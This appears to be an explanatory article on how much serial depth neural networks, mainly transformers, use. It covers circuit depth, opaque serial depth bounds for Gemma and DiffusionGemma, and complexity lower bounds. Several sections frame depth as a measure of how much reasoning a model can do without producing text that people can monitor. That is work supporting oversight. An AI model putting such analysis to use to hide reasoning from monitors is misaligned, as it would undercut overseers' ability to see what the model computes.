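# Measuring how much serial depth a neural network uses

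## What does it mean for a network to use serial depth?

Serial depth is the number of steps in a computation that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the one before. Each layer of a neural network works on what earlier layers have produced, so a network with more layers can carry out a longer sequence of dependent steps. But a trained network may not use all of this available depth when it answers a question. Deeper networks often score higher on tests of reasoning, but they usually also have more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and take more computation to train, and either could explain the higher scores.

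Measuring serial depth matters for claims about architectures, because a design that adds sequential steps is worth the extra time only if the steps themselves produce the gain in performance. It also matters for AI safety. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that sufficiently long serial reasoning in a transformer has to pass through written text, which people can monitor.

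### How a transformer computes

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an attention part moves information between token positions and a feed-forward part processes each position by itself. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector is always the sum of the original token vector and everything added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a channel that carries information between layers.

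A forward pass runs the input through all the layers once and yields one output token. During the pass, each layer can use results from earlier layers but not from later ones. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and the Qwen2.5 models examined in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) have between 28 and 64. A larger model is not necessarily deeper, even within one family, since the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters both have 28 layers.

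A network can take more steps in a row than it has layers. A looped model applies the same block of layers several times, which adds depth without adding parameters. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) writes this as h(r) = f(h(r − 1)), where f is the block and h(r) is the state after r loops. A block of L layers looped R times gives a chain of R × L layers, so 12 layers looped four times give a chain of 48. The loops must run in sequence because each starts from the state the previous one produced.

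Chain of thought also lengthens the computation. The model writes intermediate reasoning as tokens before its answer, and each token is fed back into the first layer, which can then work on what the last layer produced. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) describes the effect as full recurrence, except that the state must be passed between steps as discrete symbols. A 40-layer model that writes 100 tokens can run up to 4,000 layers in sequence, but the last layer's output is reduced to a single token each time it returns to the first layer.

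### Serial and parallel work

Adding eight numbers shows the difference between serial and parallel work. A person who keeps a running total performs seven additions in a row, and none can start before the previous one has finished. Four people can instead add the numbers in pairs, then add the four sums in pairs, then add the remaining two, which takes three rounds. Both methods use seven additions, but the longest chain of additions that must wait for one another falls from seven to three. For n numbers, the running total takes n − 1 steps and the pairwise method takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so a thousand numbers need ten rounds. The pairwise method works because the sum does not depend on how the numbers are grouped.

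A task described in seven steps therefore may not need seven steps. A parallel shortcut is a correct method that solves a step-by-step task in far fewer dependent steps, though some tasks probably have no such shortcut.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, illustrate serial depth with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many of the blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but the blanks in a hard puzzle depend on each other and have to be worked out through a long chain of steps. Many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones. Liu and colleagues criticize scaling research for commonly reporting computation as a single number, which treats width and depth as interchangeable. They also acknowledge that their argument concerns the worst case. A parallel method can solve most of the instances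 that occur in practice even when the problem is serial in general.

The same contrast appears in questions for language models. Some questions require several facts or functions in order, and each of these steps is called a hop. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt asks models to answer immediately, without chain of thought. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model needs the age before it can identify the element, so the question has two hops. Another asks for the sum of Rosalind Franklin's age at death and the number of crusades to the Holy Land. The model can recall both facts in parallel and then add them. Models did better at adding a given number of facts than at chaining the same number of hops, although the gap was smaller than Greenblatt had expected.

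### Available, required and used depth

"Depth" can refer to three quantities, which are often confused. One is available depth, the longest chain of dependent steps that a network's architecture permits. A 40-layer transformer without chain of thought has an available depth of 40 if each layer counts as one step. Counting by layer is a convention, because each layer consists of smaller operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count those operations using circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory.

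A task's required depth is the smallest number of dependent steps in which a network of reasonable size can solve it. The size limit is needed because a huge table listing every possible input with its answer would solve any task without working through the steps.

Used depth is the length of the chain of dependent steps that a trained network relies on for a given answer.

The Tesla question shows how available, required and used depth can differ. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Suppose a 40-layer network answers correctly, and assume for simplicity that each lookup takes one layer. The available depth is 40 layers. Answering the same question about any person requires two lookups in sequence, unless the network stores a separate answer for each person. But if the training text included this exact question about Tesla, the wording alone might bring up "radon". The network would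 then use one lookup and never combine the two facts. A test with invented facts rules this out, because no training text can contain the answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B Instruct could answer some two-hop questions about invented facts when the prompt supplied those facts.

Used depth can never exceed available depth, but it can exceed required depth. For example, a network that adds eight numbers by keeping a running total uses seven steps when three would be enough. Used depth can also fall below required depth on particular questions, in which case the network has remembered or guessed those answers rather than solved the task in general.

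Having many layers also doesn't guarantee that a network will learn to use them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question that required following one of these links to a year. Random guessing scores 33.3%. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. Models of that size have many more layers than two lookups need. Recent commercial models do better, with moderate accuracy on two and three hops in Greenblatt's tests, so the limit isn't inherent to the transformer architecture.

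Counting loops also does not establish how much serial depth a model uses. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) distinguishes the number of transitions a task describes from the number of times a looped model applies its layers, and warns that the two may differ because one pass updates all token positions at once. A model that runs ten loops on a ten-step problem may not be taking one step per loop.

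The phrase "effective depth" is common in this literature but has no fixed meaning. In *LoopCoder-v2* it means R × L, which is available depth. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the depth that a model relies on to produce an output, which is close to used depth. Hu and colleagues define it as the layer at which some statistic of the network's internal state crosses a threshold. They try three such statistics, which gave 43, 60 and 61 for the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B on the same set of questions. All three are proxies for used depth, and Hu and colleagues describe their metrics as somewhat unstable.

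### Used depth as a counterfactual claim

A network used a chain of a certain number of dependent steps if its answer would have been wrong with a shorter chain, all else being equal.

A network uses serial depth when its later layers build on the results of earlier ones. It isn't enough for the layers to be active, since every layer runs on every input whether or not it contributes. It also isn't enough for them to be important. For example, ten layers might each add an independent correction to the final answer. Removing any one of them could spoil the answer, but none needs another's result, so a single wide layer could make all ten corrections at once. Csordás and colleagues found something similar in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model. On arithmetic word problems, skipping a late layer affected the model's prediction but changed little in what the following layers computed.

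The "all else equal" condition in the definition is hard to meet. An added layer brings its own parameters, in which training can store facts and even finished answers, and it adds computation to every forward pass. Going from 20 to 40 layers at the same width therefore doubles the parameters and computation in the layers, as well as lengthening the network's longest chain. Csordás and colleagues plot the scores of 132 language models against their number of layers and find that deeper models generally do better, even in regressions that control for other factors related to scale. However, the models come from different families, and such regressions cannot control for every difference in how they were trained.

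An experimenter can keep the number of parameters constant by making the deeper network narrower. The number of parameters in a layer grows roughly with the square of the width, so a network with twice the layers must shrink its width by a factor of about 1.4, for instance from 2,048 to 1,448. But this also shrinks the residual stream, whose dimensions Elhage and colleagues liken to memory or bandwidth. If the deeper network does worse, the cause may be that it has less room to carry intermediate results.

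Looping a model adds serial steps and computation but no parameters, so it only partly isolates the effect of depth. *Closing the Loop* (2026) therefore compares a looped model with two ordinary networks. One has 24 layers and the same number of parameters as the looped model, 1.4 billion. The other has 72 layers and 3.9 billion parameters, and uses as much computation per answer as the looped model does when it runs three loops. Neither matches the looped model's training computation, because the looped model trains with four loops, which takes about four times the computation per token of the smaller network and 1.4 times that of the larger. Extra computation could explain a win over the 24-layer network, and having fewer parameters could explain a loss to the 72-layer one. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) instead holds depth constant and varies the number of distinct parameters,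 then tests whether looped models lose most on tasks that depend on stored information. Each of these is a matched comparison, meaning that it holds a specified quantity equal, and the choice of quantity determines which explanation the experiment can rule out.

The counterfactual "if the chain had been shorter" is also ambiguous. It may refer to the same trained network with a layer removed, or to another network that had fewer layers from the start. These can give opposite results. Removing a layer may make the network fail even if that layer did no essential step, because the later layers receive vectors unlike any they received in training. A shallow network trained from scratch may succeed by a different method, even if the deep network does use a long chain.

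### Rival explanations

A deeper or looped network can get more answers right without using a longer chain of serial steps. It may have more parameters or have been trained with more computation. It may have memorised the answers, or it may be guessing well, either by luck or through a statistical shortcut, which is a cue or learned association that leads to the right answer without the intended computation. It may also be doing more work in parallel, with more room at each step or with a parallel shortcut.

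## How many steps in sequence could a network take at most?

A network's available depth is an upper limit on its used depth. Researchers can estimate available depth from the architecture alone, without training or running the network.

The simplest estimate is the number of layers, but "layer" has no exact meaning. A transformer layer contains normalization operations, which rescale a vector to a standard size, and people may disagree about whether to count these as layers too. Attention also takes more consecutive operations than a single matrix multiplication, so two networks with the same number of layers can take different numbers of steps in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count elementary operations.

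### Circuit depth

A circuit is a diagram of a computation. Numbers enter on input wires, gates perform simple operations on them, and wires carry the results to other gates or to the output. No wire leads back to an earlier gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. The other applies a function to a single number, for example the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. All numbers have the same fixed precision.

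The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so with enough processors the running time depends on the depth, not the total number of gates.

Different circuits can compute the same function. The two ways of adding eight numbers in the previous section both take seven gates, but one circuit has a depth of seven and the other a depth of three. The circuit depth of a function is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it, provided the circuit is not too large. For a network with S parameters that computes a function f, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write this as

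Depth(f) = min over circuits C of size poly(S) of (max over paths P in C of length(P)).

The size limit, poly(S), means the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of S, such as S² or S³. This rules out a lookup table of every possible answer, which for n yes-or-no inputs needs a depth of only about n but has 2ⁿ entries. With 300 inputs, the table would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms. Liu and colleagues likewise note that trading depth for exponentially greater width is possible in principle but intractable in practice.

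A polynomial limit describes how circuits grow across a family of ever larger networks, so it doesn't give a definite maximum for any single network. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) instead use a fixed limit of 10²⁶ gates in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They estimate that this is about a million times more than current frontier models need.

### A worked example

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The neurons within a layer work in parallel, so only the steps inside one neuron add to the depth:

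- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies a ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second hidden layer, each neuron multiplies four inputs by weights (1 step), adds the four products in pairs (2 steps) and applies a ReLU (1 step), which makes 4 steps.
- The output neuron multiplies four inputs by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3 steps.

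The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps. Making the network wider adds few steps. With 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer, each sum would take ten rounds instead of two, raising the total from 9 to 25.

Nine is an upper bound on this network's circuit depth, and the true depth is 1. The network turns one number into one number, the graph of its output consists of straight segments, and the rules allow any such function as one gate. Real language models take in far too many numbers for this trick to work, but the example shows how far a straightforward count can exceed the minimum. Finding the minimum for a real network is probably intractable, because it would require searching all possible circuits. However, any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound, and all the figures below are such bounds.

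### Opaque serial depth

A model that writes a chain of thought is equivalent to one large circuit made of many copies of the network, and the circuit's longest path grows with every token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want to know how much of this computation can happen without producing anything a person could read. They mark some points in the circuit as interpretable, usually the input and output tokens, and measure the longest path between two interpretable points that doesn't pass through another. They call the length of this path the opaque serial depth.

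The algorithm starts at an interpretable point and works backward through the operations that feed into it, stopping wherever it reaches another interpretable point. At each operation, it takes the largest depth among the inputs and adds the depth of the operation. Combining n numbers by an operation such as addition adds log₂ n steps, rounded up.

In an ordinary transformer, every path ends at a written token, so opaque serial depth equals the depth of one forward pass. This is also the available depth of a model that must answer in a single pass.

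### Bounds for the Gemma 3 models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models by hand and with software that reads the models' code. The figures assume the longest text each model accepts, about 32,000 tokens for the smallest model and 128,000 for the others.

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
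| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The bounds count elementary operations. Most layers of the 1B model contribute 169 steps each: 71 from attention, 28 from the feed-forward part, 68 from four normalizations and 2 from additions to the residual stream. The normalizations, which a count of layers would normally ignore, make up 40% of the depth. Text length matters much less. In 22 of the 26 layers, attention covers only a window of 512 tokens. Doubling the text adds two steps in each of the other four layers, or eight in total.

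The software gives higher figures because it follows the operations as the code lists them. For example, a neuron may add up six products and then add a constant. The software counts five steps, but four are enough if the constant is included in the sum from the start.

The choice of gates makes an even larger difference. Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so a single gate can multiply two inputs by their weights, add the products and apply a ReLU. They also pack two 16-bit numbers into one and calculate normalization factors in parallel with other operations. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand for the same network.

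A single bound therefore means little without others from the same method. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies that keep their architectures secret report depth as a multiple of a public model's. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) and other news articles reported that OpenAI's Astra model uses looped layers. OpenAI's chief scientist then made a similar comparison, saying that the depth of the computation in the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Such a ratio is informative only if both figures follow the same counting rule.

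Comparisons between designs can also be confounded by other differences between the models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their software on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many alternative feed-forward parts. The model used about as many parameters per token as Gemma 3 12B, but its bound was 4,096 instead of 11,268. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. But this model had 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and its bound was for a text of 512 tokens instead of 128,000, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the experts.

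For conventional transformers, the number of layers is still a reasonable guide. Sheffield and colleagues find that it correlates strongly with their measure of depth across open models. Their approximate formula is L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), where L is the number of layers, d is the width and S here is the length of the text in tokens. Depth grows in proportion to L but only logarithmically with d and S.

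### How depth grows in other architectures

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also work out how depth grows as a model gets larger or handles longer texts. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the width, T the number of tokens and K the number of reasoning steps that the model does not write out. O(...) leaves out constant factors.

| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer | O(L(log T + log D)) |
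| Recurrent network | O((L + T) log D) |
| Continuous latent reasoning | O(K × L(log T + log D)) |

In a transformer, attention sums over all T tokens, which takes log T sequential steps if the terms are added in pairs. A recurrent network carries a state from each token to the next, so a path can run through every token. Continuous latent reasoning feeds the final vector, instead of a written token, back into the first layer. If these vectors are not interpretable, each repetition adds the depth of another forward pass.

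Suppose a model with 50 layers and a width of 4,096 processes a text of 100,000 tokens. If we leave out the constants, the expression for a transformer comes to 1,450 and the one for a recurrent network to about 1.2 million. With 1,000 steps of latent reasoning, the transformer's figure rises to 1.45 million.

A model that runs one token at a time isn't always this deep. Mamba usually passes a hidden state from token to token, but it has an equivalent parallel form, so Sheffield and colleagues assign it only moderately more depth than a comparable transformer.

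In a looped network, multiplying the depth of the looped block by the number of loops gives the right total only if a token's early loops cannot read what later loops produced at previous tokens. Sheffield and colleagues point to a proposed design that shares stored results between loops, so a path can return to an early loop at each new token. The maximum depth then grows in proportion to the length of the text, even though the number of loops per token stays fixed.

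### DiffusionGemma and the choice of interpretable points

Opaque serial depth can change enormously depending on which points are treated as interpretable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, writes text in blocks of 256 tokens. It starts each block with random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds, it passes on the current tokens, which people can read. It also passes on a vector for each position that blends the likely tokens, and people can't read these vectors.

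In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), Engels, McDougall and colleagues calculate a bound of 608,016 for DiffusionGemma if the vectors are uninterpretable, because a path can then run through all 48 rounds. If the vectors are interpretable, every path ends after one round and the bound falls to 23,571. The comparable Gemma 4 model, which writes one token at a time, has a bound of 21,235, so DiffusionGemma's bound is 28.6 times as large in the first case and 1.1 times as large in the second.

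The higher figure is a worst case, since DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds. Its two bounds differ by 12,435 steps for each extra round, so a typical run would have a bound of roughly 160,000 to 210,000 steps, eight to ten times that of Gemma 4. The Gemma 4 figure is itself too high because both models use a mixture of experts, and the software counts the sorting that groups tokens by expert, even though the model later reverses it and it adds no real depth.

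Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors are interpretable by removing most of the information in them. They kept only the tokens that the model gave a probability of at least 3%, and its scores on coding, mathematics and science tests did not fall. On 800 user prompts, even in the earliest rounds, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched a token at or near the same position in the final text, or were similar to one in meaning. The vectors therefore seem to contain mostly guesses about the final text.

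But a model can use readable guesses in ways that the finished text does not show. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs, the model first wrote the 3, used it to calculate later numbers, and only then replaced it. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their case for treating the vectors as interpretable "is not airtight".

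Sheffield and colleagues classify the blended vectors as opaque because their rule accepts only outputs that the model first learned to produce by imitating text or other material that people understand. They also expect methods for interpreting such vectors to work less well as models grow. Their rule has the advantage that developers can apply it before training, whereas the tests by Engels and colleagues need a finished model.

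The disagreement is only about what people can read. DiffusionGemma's rounds run one after another whether or not the vectors are treated as interpretable, so the serial depth available for writing a block is the same.

### What an upper bound leaves open

An upper bound can show that a network is too shallow for a task. If Gemma 3 1B can perform at most 4,490 steps in sequence, it cannot solve in one pass a task that requires 5,000 sequential steps of the same kind. But a high bound does not show that the network uses a long chain. The software computes the bound from the architecture alone, so a trained network gets the same figure as one with random weights. Measurements inside trained networks, covered in a later section, suggest that some use much less depth than they have.

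The steps on the longest path may also contribute little. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses a normalization procedure twice in each of its 61 layers, and each use adds about 100 steps, for about 12,200 steps in total. The procedure works on only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters, so it cannot do substantial reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard the model's high step count as a flaw in their definition. Without these operations, the longest remaining path through the model is 25% shorter.

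An elementary operation does not correspond to a step of reasoning. In Gemma 3 1B, adding up the products for a single neuron can take 11 operations in sequence, and recalling one fact may take several layers. A bound of 4,490 operations is therefore not a direct measure of how many reasoning hops the model can follow.

Even if we knew the exact circuit depth, we would not know how much depth the network uses. Circuit depth is the fewest sequential steps in which the network's whole function can be computed, and the network may use more, for example by adding numbers one at a time to a running total. Circuit depth also has to be enough for every possible input, so it can be much greater than the depth a network needs for an easy question.

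## Which tasks cannot be solved in fewer steps?

A correct answer to a ten-step question is evidence of a ten-step chain only if no parallel shortcut gives the same answer in fewer steps. Many familiar tasks have such a shortcut. For most of the others, researchers conjecture that no shortcut exists but have not proved it.

### Composing permutations in pairs

The pairwise method works not only for sums but also for some tasks in which order matters, such as applying a series of permutations. A permutation is a rearrangement of objects, for example a shuffle of five cups in a row. Swapping the first and second cups and then the second and third moves the first cup to third place. Doing the two swaps in the opposite order moves it only to second place.

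Composing eight shuffles one after another takes seven steps. But as with sums, we can group neighbouring shuffles in any way without changing the result, as long as we keep their order. Four people can therefore compose shuffles 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8 at the same time, and two more rounds give the overall shuffle.

The shorter chain requires more work per step. Someone who follows a ball under a cup only has to remember one position. The person who composes shuffles 5 and 6 doesn't know where the ball will be by then, so they have to work out where all five cups would go.

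Memorisation can remove a further round. Five objects have 120 permutations, which make 14,400 ordered pairs. A network that has stored the product of every pair can replace neighbouring inputs with their product as it reads them. That leaves four permutations, which take two rounds. Even if a lookup counts as a step, a larger table saves steps, because storing the products of all 207 million sequences of four permutations replaces two rounds with one lookup.

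Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, describe this trade in general terms. A network could process a sequence of T inputs in √T layers if each layer handled √T inputs at once. But unless there were structure to exploit, its width would have to grow exponentially with √T. For 100 shuffles of five cups, each of the ten layers would need a table with about 6 × 10²⁰ entries. They therefore count only shortcuts of polynomial width.

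### Shortcuts for finite automata

Following the ball is an example of running a finite automaton, which has a limited number of states and a rule δ that gives the next state from the current state and the next input. In symbols, q(t) = δ(q(t − 1), σ(t)), where q is the state and σ is the input. The definition looks sequential because each state depends on the one before.

However, Liu, Ash and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton on T inputs with a depth of order log T. The proof generalizes the cup example. Each input corresponds to a list that gives the next state for every current state. Two lists combine into one that covers both inputs, so the network can combine lists in pairs without knowing which state the automaton is in. The lists have one entry per state, so the width depends on the number of states but not on T.

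Some automata need even less depth. One way to compute parity, which is whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s, is to go through the sequence and flip a bit at each 1. A transformer can compute it in a single layer. Attention averages over all positions at once, which amounts to counting the 1s, and the feed-forward part then determines whether the count is odd. A memory cell that keeps the last value written to it also takes one layer, because attention can go directly to the most recent write.

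Liu, Ash and colleagues show that transformers can simulate every "solvable" automaton at a depth that does not grow with T. Their proof uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965 to break an automaton down into simple parts that feed into one another. For a solvable automaton, these parts are counters and memory cells, and one layer is enough to simulate each.

Counting can solve some tasks in which order matters. One example is tracking the corners of a triangular tile through a sequence of turns and flips, which together can produce all six permutations of the corners. Turning and then flipping gives a different result from flipping and then turning, so counting the turns and flips is not enough. But a network can solve the task in two stages of counting, however long the sequence is. It first works out, for every position in the sequence, whether the number of earlier flips is odd or even.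 It then adds up the turns, treating each one as clockwise or anticlockwise according to that parity.

Permutations of four objects also break down into stages of this kind, but permutations of five objects don't. Of the 120 permutations of five objects, the 60 that can be made with an even number of swaps form a group called A5. The order in which these permutations are applied matters, and the group can't be broken into simpler stages. Any automaton whose inputs can generate A5 is non-solvable, and the best known method for it is the pairwise one, with a depth of order log T.

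### How the learned shortcuts fared

Training may not find a shortcut even when one exists. Liu, Ash and colleagues tested this by training small transformers with 1 to 16 layers to predict the state of 19 automata after every input in random sequences of 100. For every automaton, including permutations of five objects, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences. The networks could not have memorised the answers, because they trained on at most a million sequences, and even two kinds of input allow 2¹⁰⁰. Automata in which the order of inputs matters tended to need deeper networks. Training was also unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell as it continued.

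The shortcuts did worse on unfamiliar inputs. In the parity task, ones and zeros were equally likely during training. Accuracy fell when the test sequences contained a different share of ones, with most errors at counts that had been rare in training. We would expect this from a network that counts the ones and has learned separately which counts are odd. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Varying the position labels during training helped but did not solve the problem. In the same tests, an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, stayed at 100% accuracy, as did a transformer that wrote out the intermediate states and was trained to attend mainly to recent states.

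Failure on longer inputs therefore does not show that a network lacks the depth it needs, since parity takes one layer at any length. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) use C-RASP, a simple programming language based on counting, to characterize the automaton tasks that transformers can extend to longer inputs. Neither parity nor the memory cell can be written in C-RASP, though a single layer can represent each. Yang and colleagues also trained transformers on two very similar patterns of the letters a and b, with sequences of up to 50 letters, and tested them on up to 150. Results on the longer sequences differed sharply between the two patterns, and earlier theories based on what a transformer can represent did not explain the difference.

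### Permutations of five objects

Proving that a task has no shortcut means ruling out every possible method. For permutations of five objects, the argument assumes that one class of problems, NC¹, is larger than another, TC⁰. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with gates that take a majority vote over any number of inputs. NC¹ contains those that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve with gates that take only a few inputs each. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* that TC⁰ lies within NC¹, but nobody has proved that NC¹ is larger.

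A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming polynomial width and limited numerical precision. In 1986, David Barrington proved that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If a fixed-depth transformer could compose any number of these permutations, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be equal. Most specialists believe that the two classes differ, but Yang and colleagues describe the question as still open after 40 years. The lower bound therefore depends on an unproven conjecture, and it rules out only fixed depth. Even if the conjecture is true, composing a thousand permutations needs far fewer than 999 steps.

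### Pointer chasing

In pointer chasing, each lookup determines where to look next. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a version that uses a string of letters. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is a. The previous a is followed by b, which is the answer after one hop. The b before that one is followed by c, which is the answer after two hops.

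When k is large, a transformer can follow k hops in far fewer than k steps, even though each lookup depends on the one before, because it can start from every position at once. After an initial stage, each position stores a pointer to the place one hop away. Each position then reads the pointer stored at that place, which gives it a pointer to the place two hops away. Repeating this gives four hops, then eight, then sixteen. Sanford and colleagues prove that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough, so six layers are enough for 16 hops, and the small transformers they trained followed the same rule.

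The matching lower bound depends on a conjecture about machines that each hold a small part of the input and exchange messages in rounds. The conjecture is that such machines need on the order of log N rounds to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points. If this is correct, pointer chasing needs a depth of order log k when the network's width times its number of attention heads grows more slowly than k.

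The type of network also matters. Sanford and colleagues prove, without relying on an unproven conjecture, that a recurrent network needs either k layers or a very large width. A recurrent network reads the string from left to right, but the hops lead backward, so by the time the network has computed which letter to look up, it has already passed that letter. A long serial chain is not enough if its steps come in the wrong order for the task.

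Doubling also works for graph connectivity, the question of whether a path joins two points in a network of links. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) have a transformer find all pairs joined by a path of at most one link, then at most two, then at most four. The transformer's depth grows with the logarithm of the number of points. Under standard conjectures, no fixed depth is enough for graphs of every size.

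### Sequential function composition

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove a lower bound without relying on an unproven conjecture. In their task, the prompt contains L lookup tables and a query. The first table maps a starting value to a new value, and each later table maps the latest value and one item from the query to the next value. An (L + 1)-layer transformer can solve the task with a small width, but an L-layer transformer needs a width that grows as a power of the prompt length.

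This is close to one layer per step, but the requirement depends on how the prompt is arranged. The tables appear in reverse order, so the last one to be used comes first. In the transformers behind most language models, each position can read only earlier positions, so the positions that hold the last table can't read the values that determine which entry is needed. The proof relies on this restriction. If every position could read the whole prompt, the tables could be composed in pairs, and a depth of order log L would be enough.

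Chen and colleagues also explain why similar proofs are rare. A comparable lower bound for transformers that can read in both directions would imply a major advance in lower bounds for TC⁰ circuits. The best bounds proven so far show only that those circuits need slightly more wires than inputs.

The type of layer matters as well. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to models that mix ordinary attention with linear attention, a variant that uses less compute and carries a summary of fixed size from token to token. It proves that L − 1 layers of ordinary attention cannot solve the task at small width, even if 2^(3L²) layers of linear attention follow each one. For two tables, one layer of ordinary attention and 4,096 layers of linear attention are not enough, but three layers of ordinary attention are. Counting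 layers would therefore rank these two networks in the wrong order for this task.

### P-complete problems

All the tasks so far can be solved at logarithmic depth, at least if the prompt is arranged favourably. Liu and colleagues, in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, look for problems that need much more depth. They call a problem inherently serial if no network of polynomial width can solve it at polylogarithmic depth, meaning depth that grows no faster than some fixed power of log N.

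The main candidates are P-complete problems. Any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time can be translated into a P-complete problem, and the translation is easy to do in parallel. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore give a fast parallel method for every polynomial-time problem. Complexity theorists generally believe that no such method exists, but no one has proved it.

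One example is Rule 110, which updates a row of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours, which gives eight cases. These eight cases are enough for Rule 110 to carry out any computation, given enough cells and steps. Working out the output of a given logic circuit is another P-complete problem. Liu and colleagues also hypothesize that answering mathematical questions is inherently serial.

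P-completeness doesn't establish their claim that finding a cell's value in row N requires simulating every step in sequence. After ten steps, a cell depends on 21 cells of the original row, which have about 2.1 million possible combinations. A table of that size can advance the row ten steps in one lookup, so 1,000 steps take 100 lookups. For longer runs, the number of steps per lookup can grow with log N while the table stays polynomial in size. The conjecture rules out polylogarithmic depth but would allow a depth of √N, for example.

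### From growth rates to numbers of layers

None of these results gives the minimum number of layers for a particular input length. A statement such as "depth of order log T" leaves out constant factors and describes what happens as T grows without limit. At any single length, some fixed depth is enough, so the conditional bound for permutations of five objects doesn't determine whether 12 layers can handle a sequence of 50 permutations.

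At realistic sequence lengths, a "fixed-depth" solution can be deeper than a "logarithmic-depth" one. The depth that Liu, Ash and colleagues give for solvable automata grows with the number of states, |Q|, as |Q|² log |Q|. For ten states, this is about 330, taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constants, while log₂ T is only about 7 for a sequence of T = 100 inputs.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove by construction that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to recognise any pattern that a finite automaton can check in n tokens, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 tokens and 80 layers for 262,144. If the network has to reuse the same block of layers, their construction needs 8⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9 layers, so it handles only four tokens with 32 layers.

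These figures are guarantees, and trained networks can do better. On the A5 task, Merrill and Sabharwal fitted the number of layers needed for n tokens as 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, counting a network as successful up to the last position where it was at least 95% accurate. For 24 layers, the fit gives about 310 tokens, whereas the construction guarantees only 16. Width was a poor substitute for depth, since each doubling of the width of a six-layer network added only about seven tokens.

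A construction may also need an unrealistic amount of space. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for graph connectivity takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n points, so they calculate that 80 layers can handle 2.1 billion points. But the method also needs n³ extra tokens, or about 10²⁸ in this case. It would need about 2.1 million even for 128 points, the most that 32 layers can handle.

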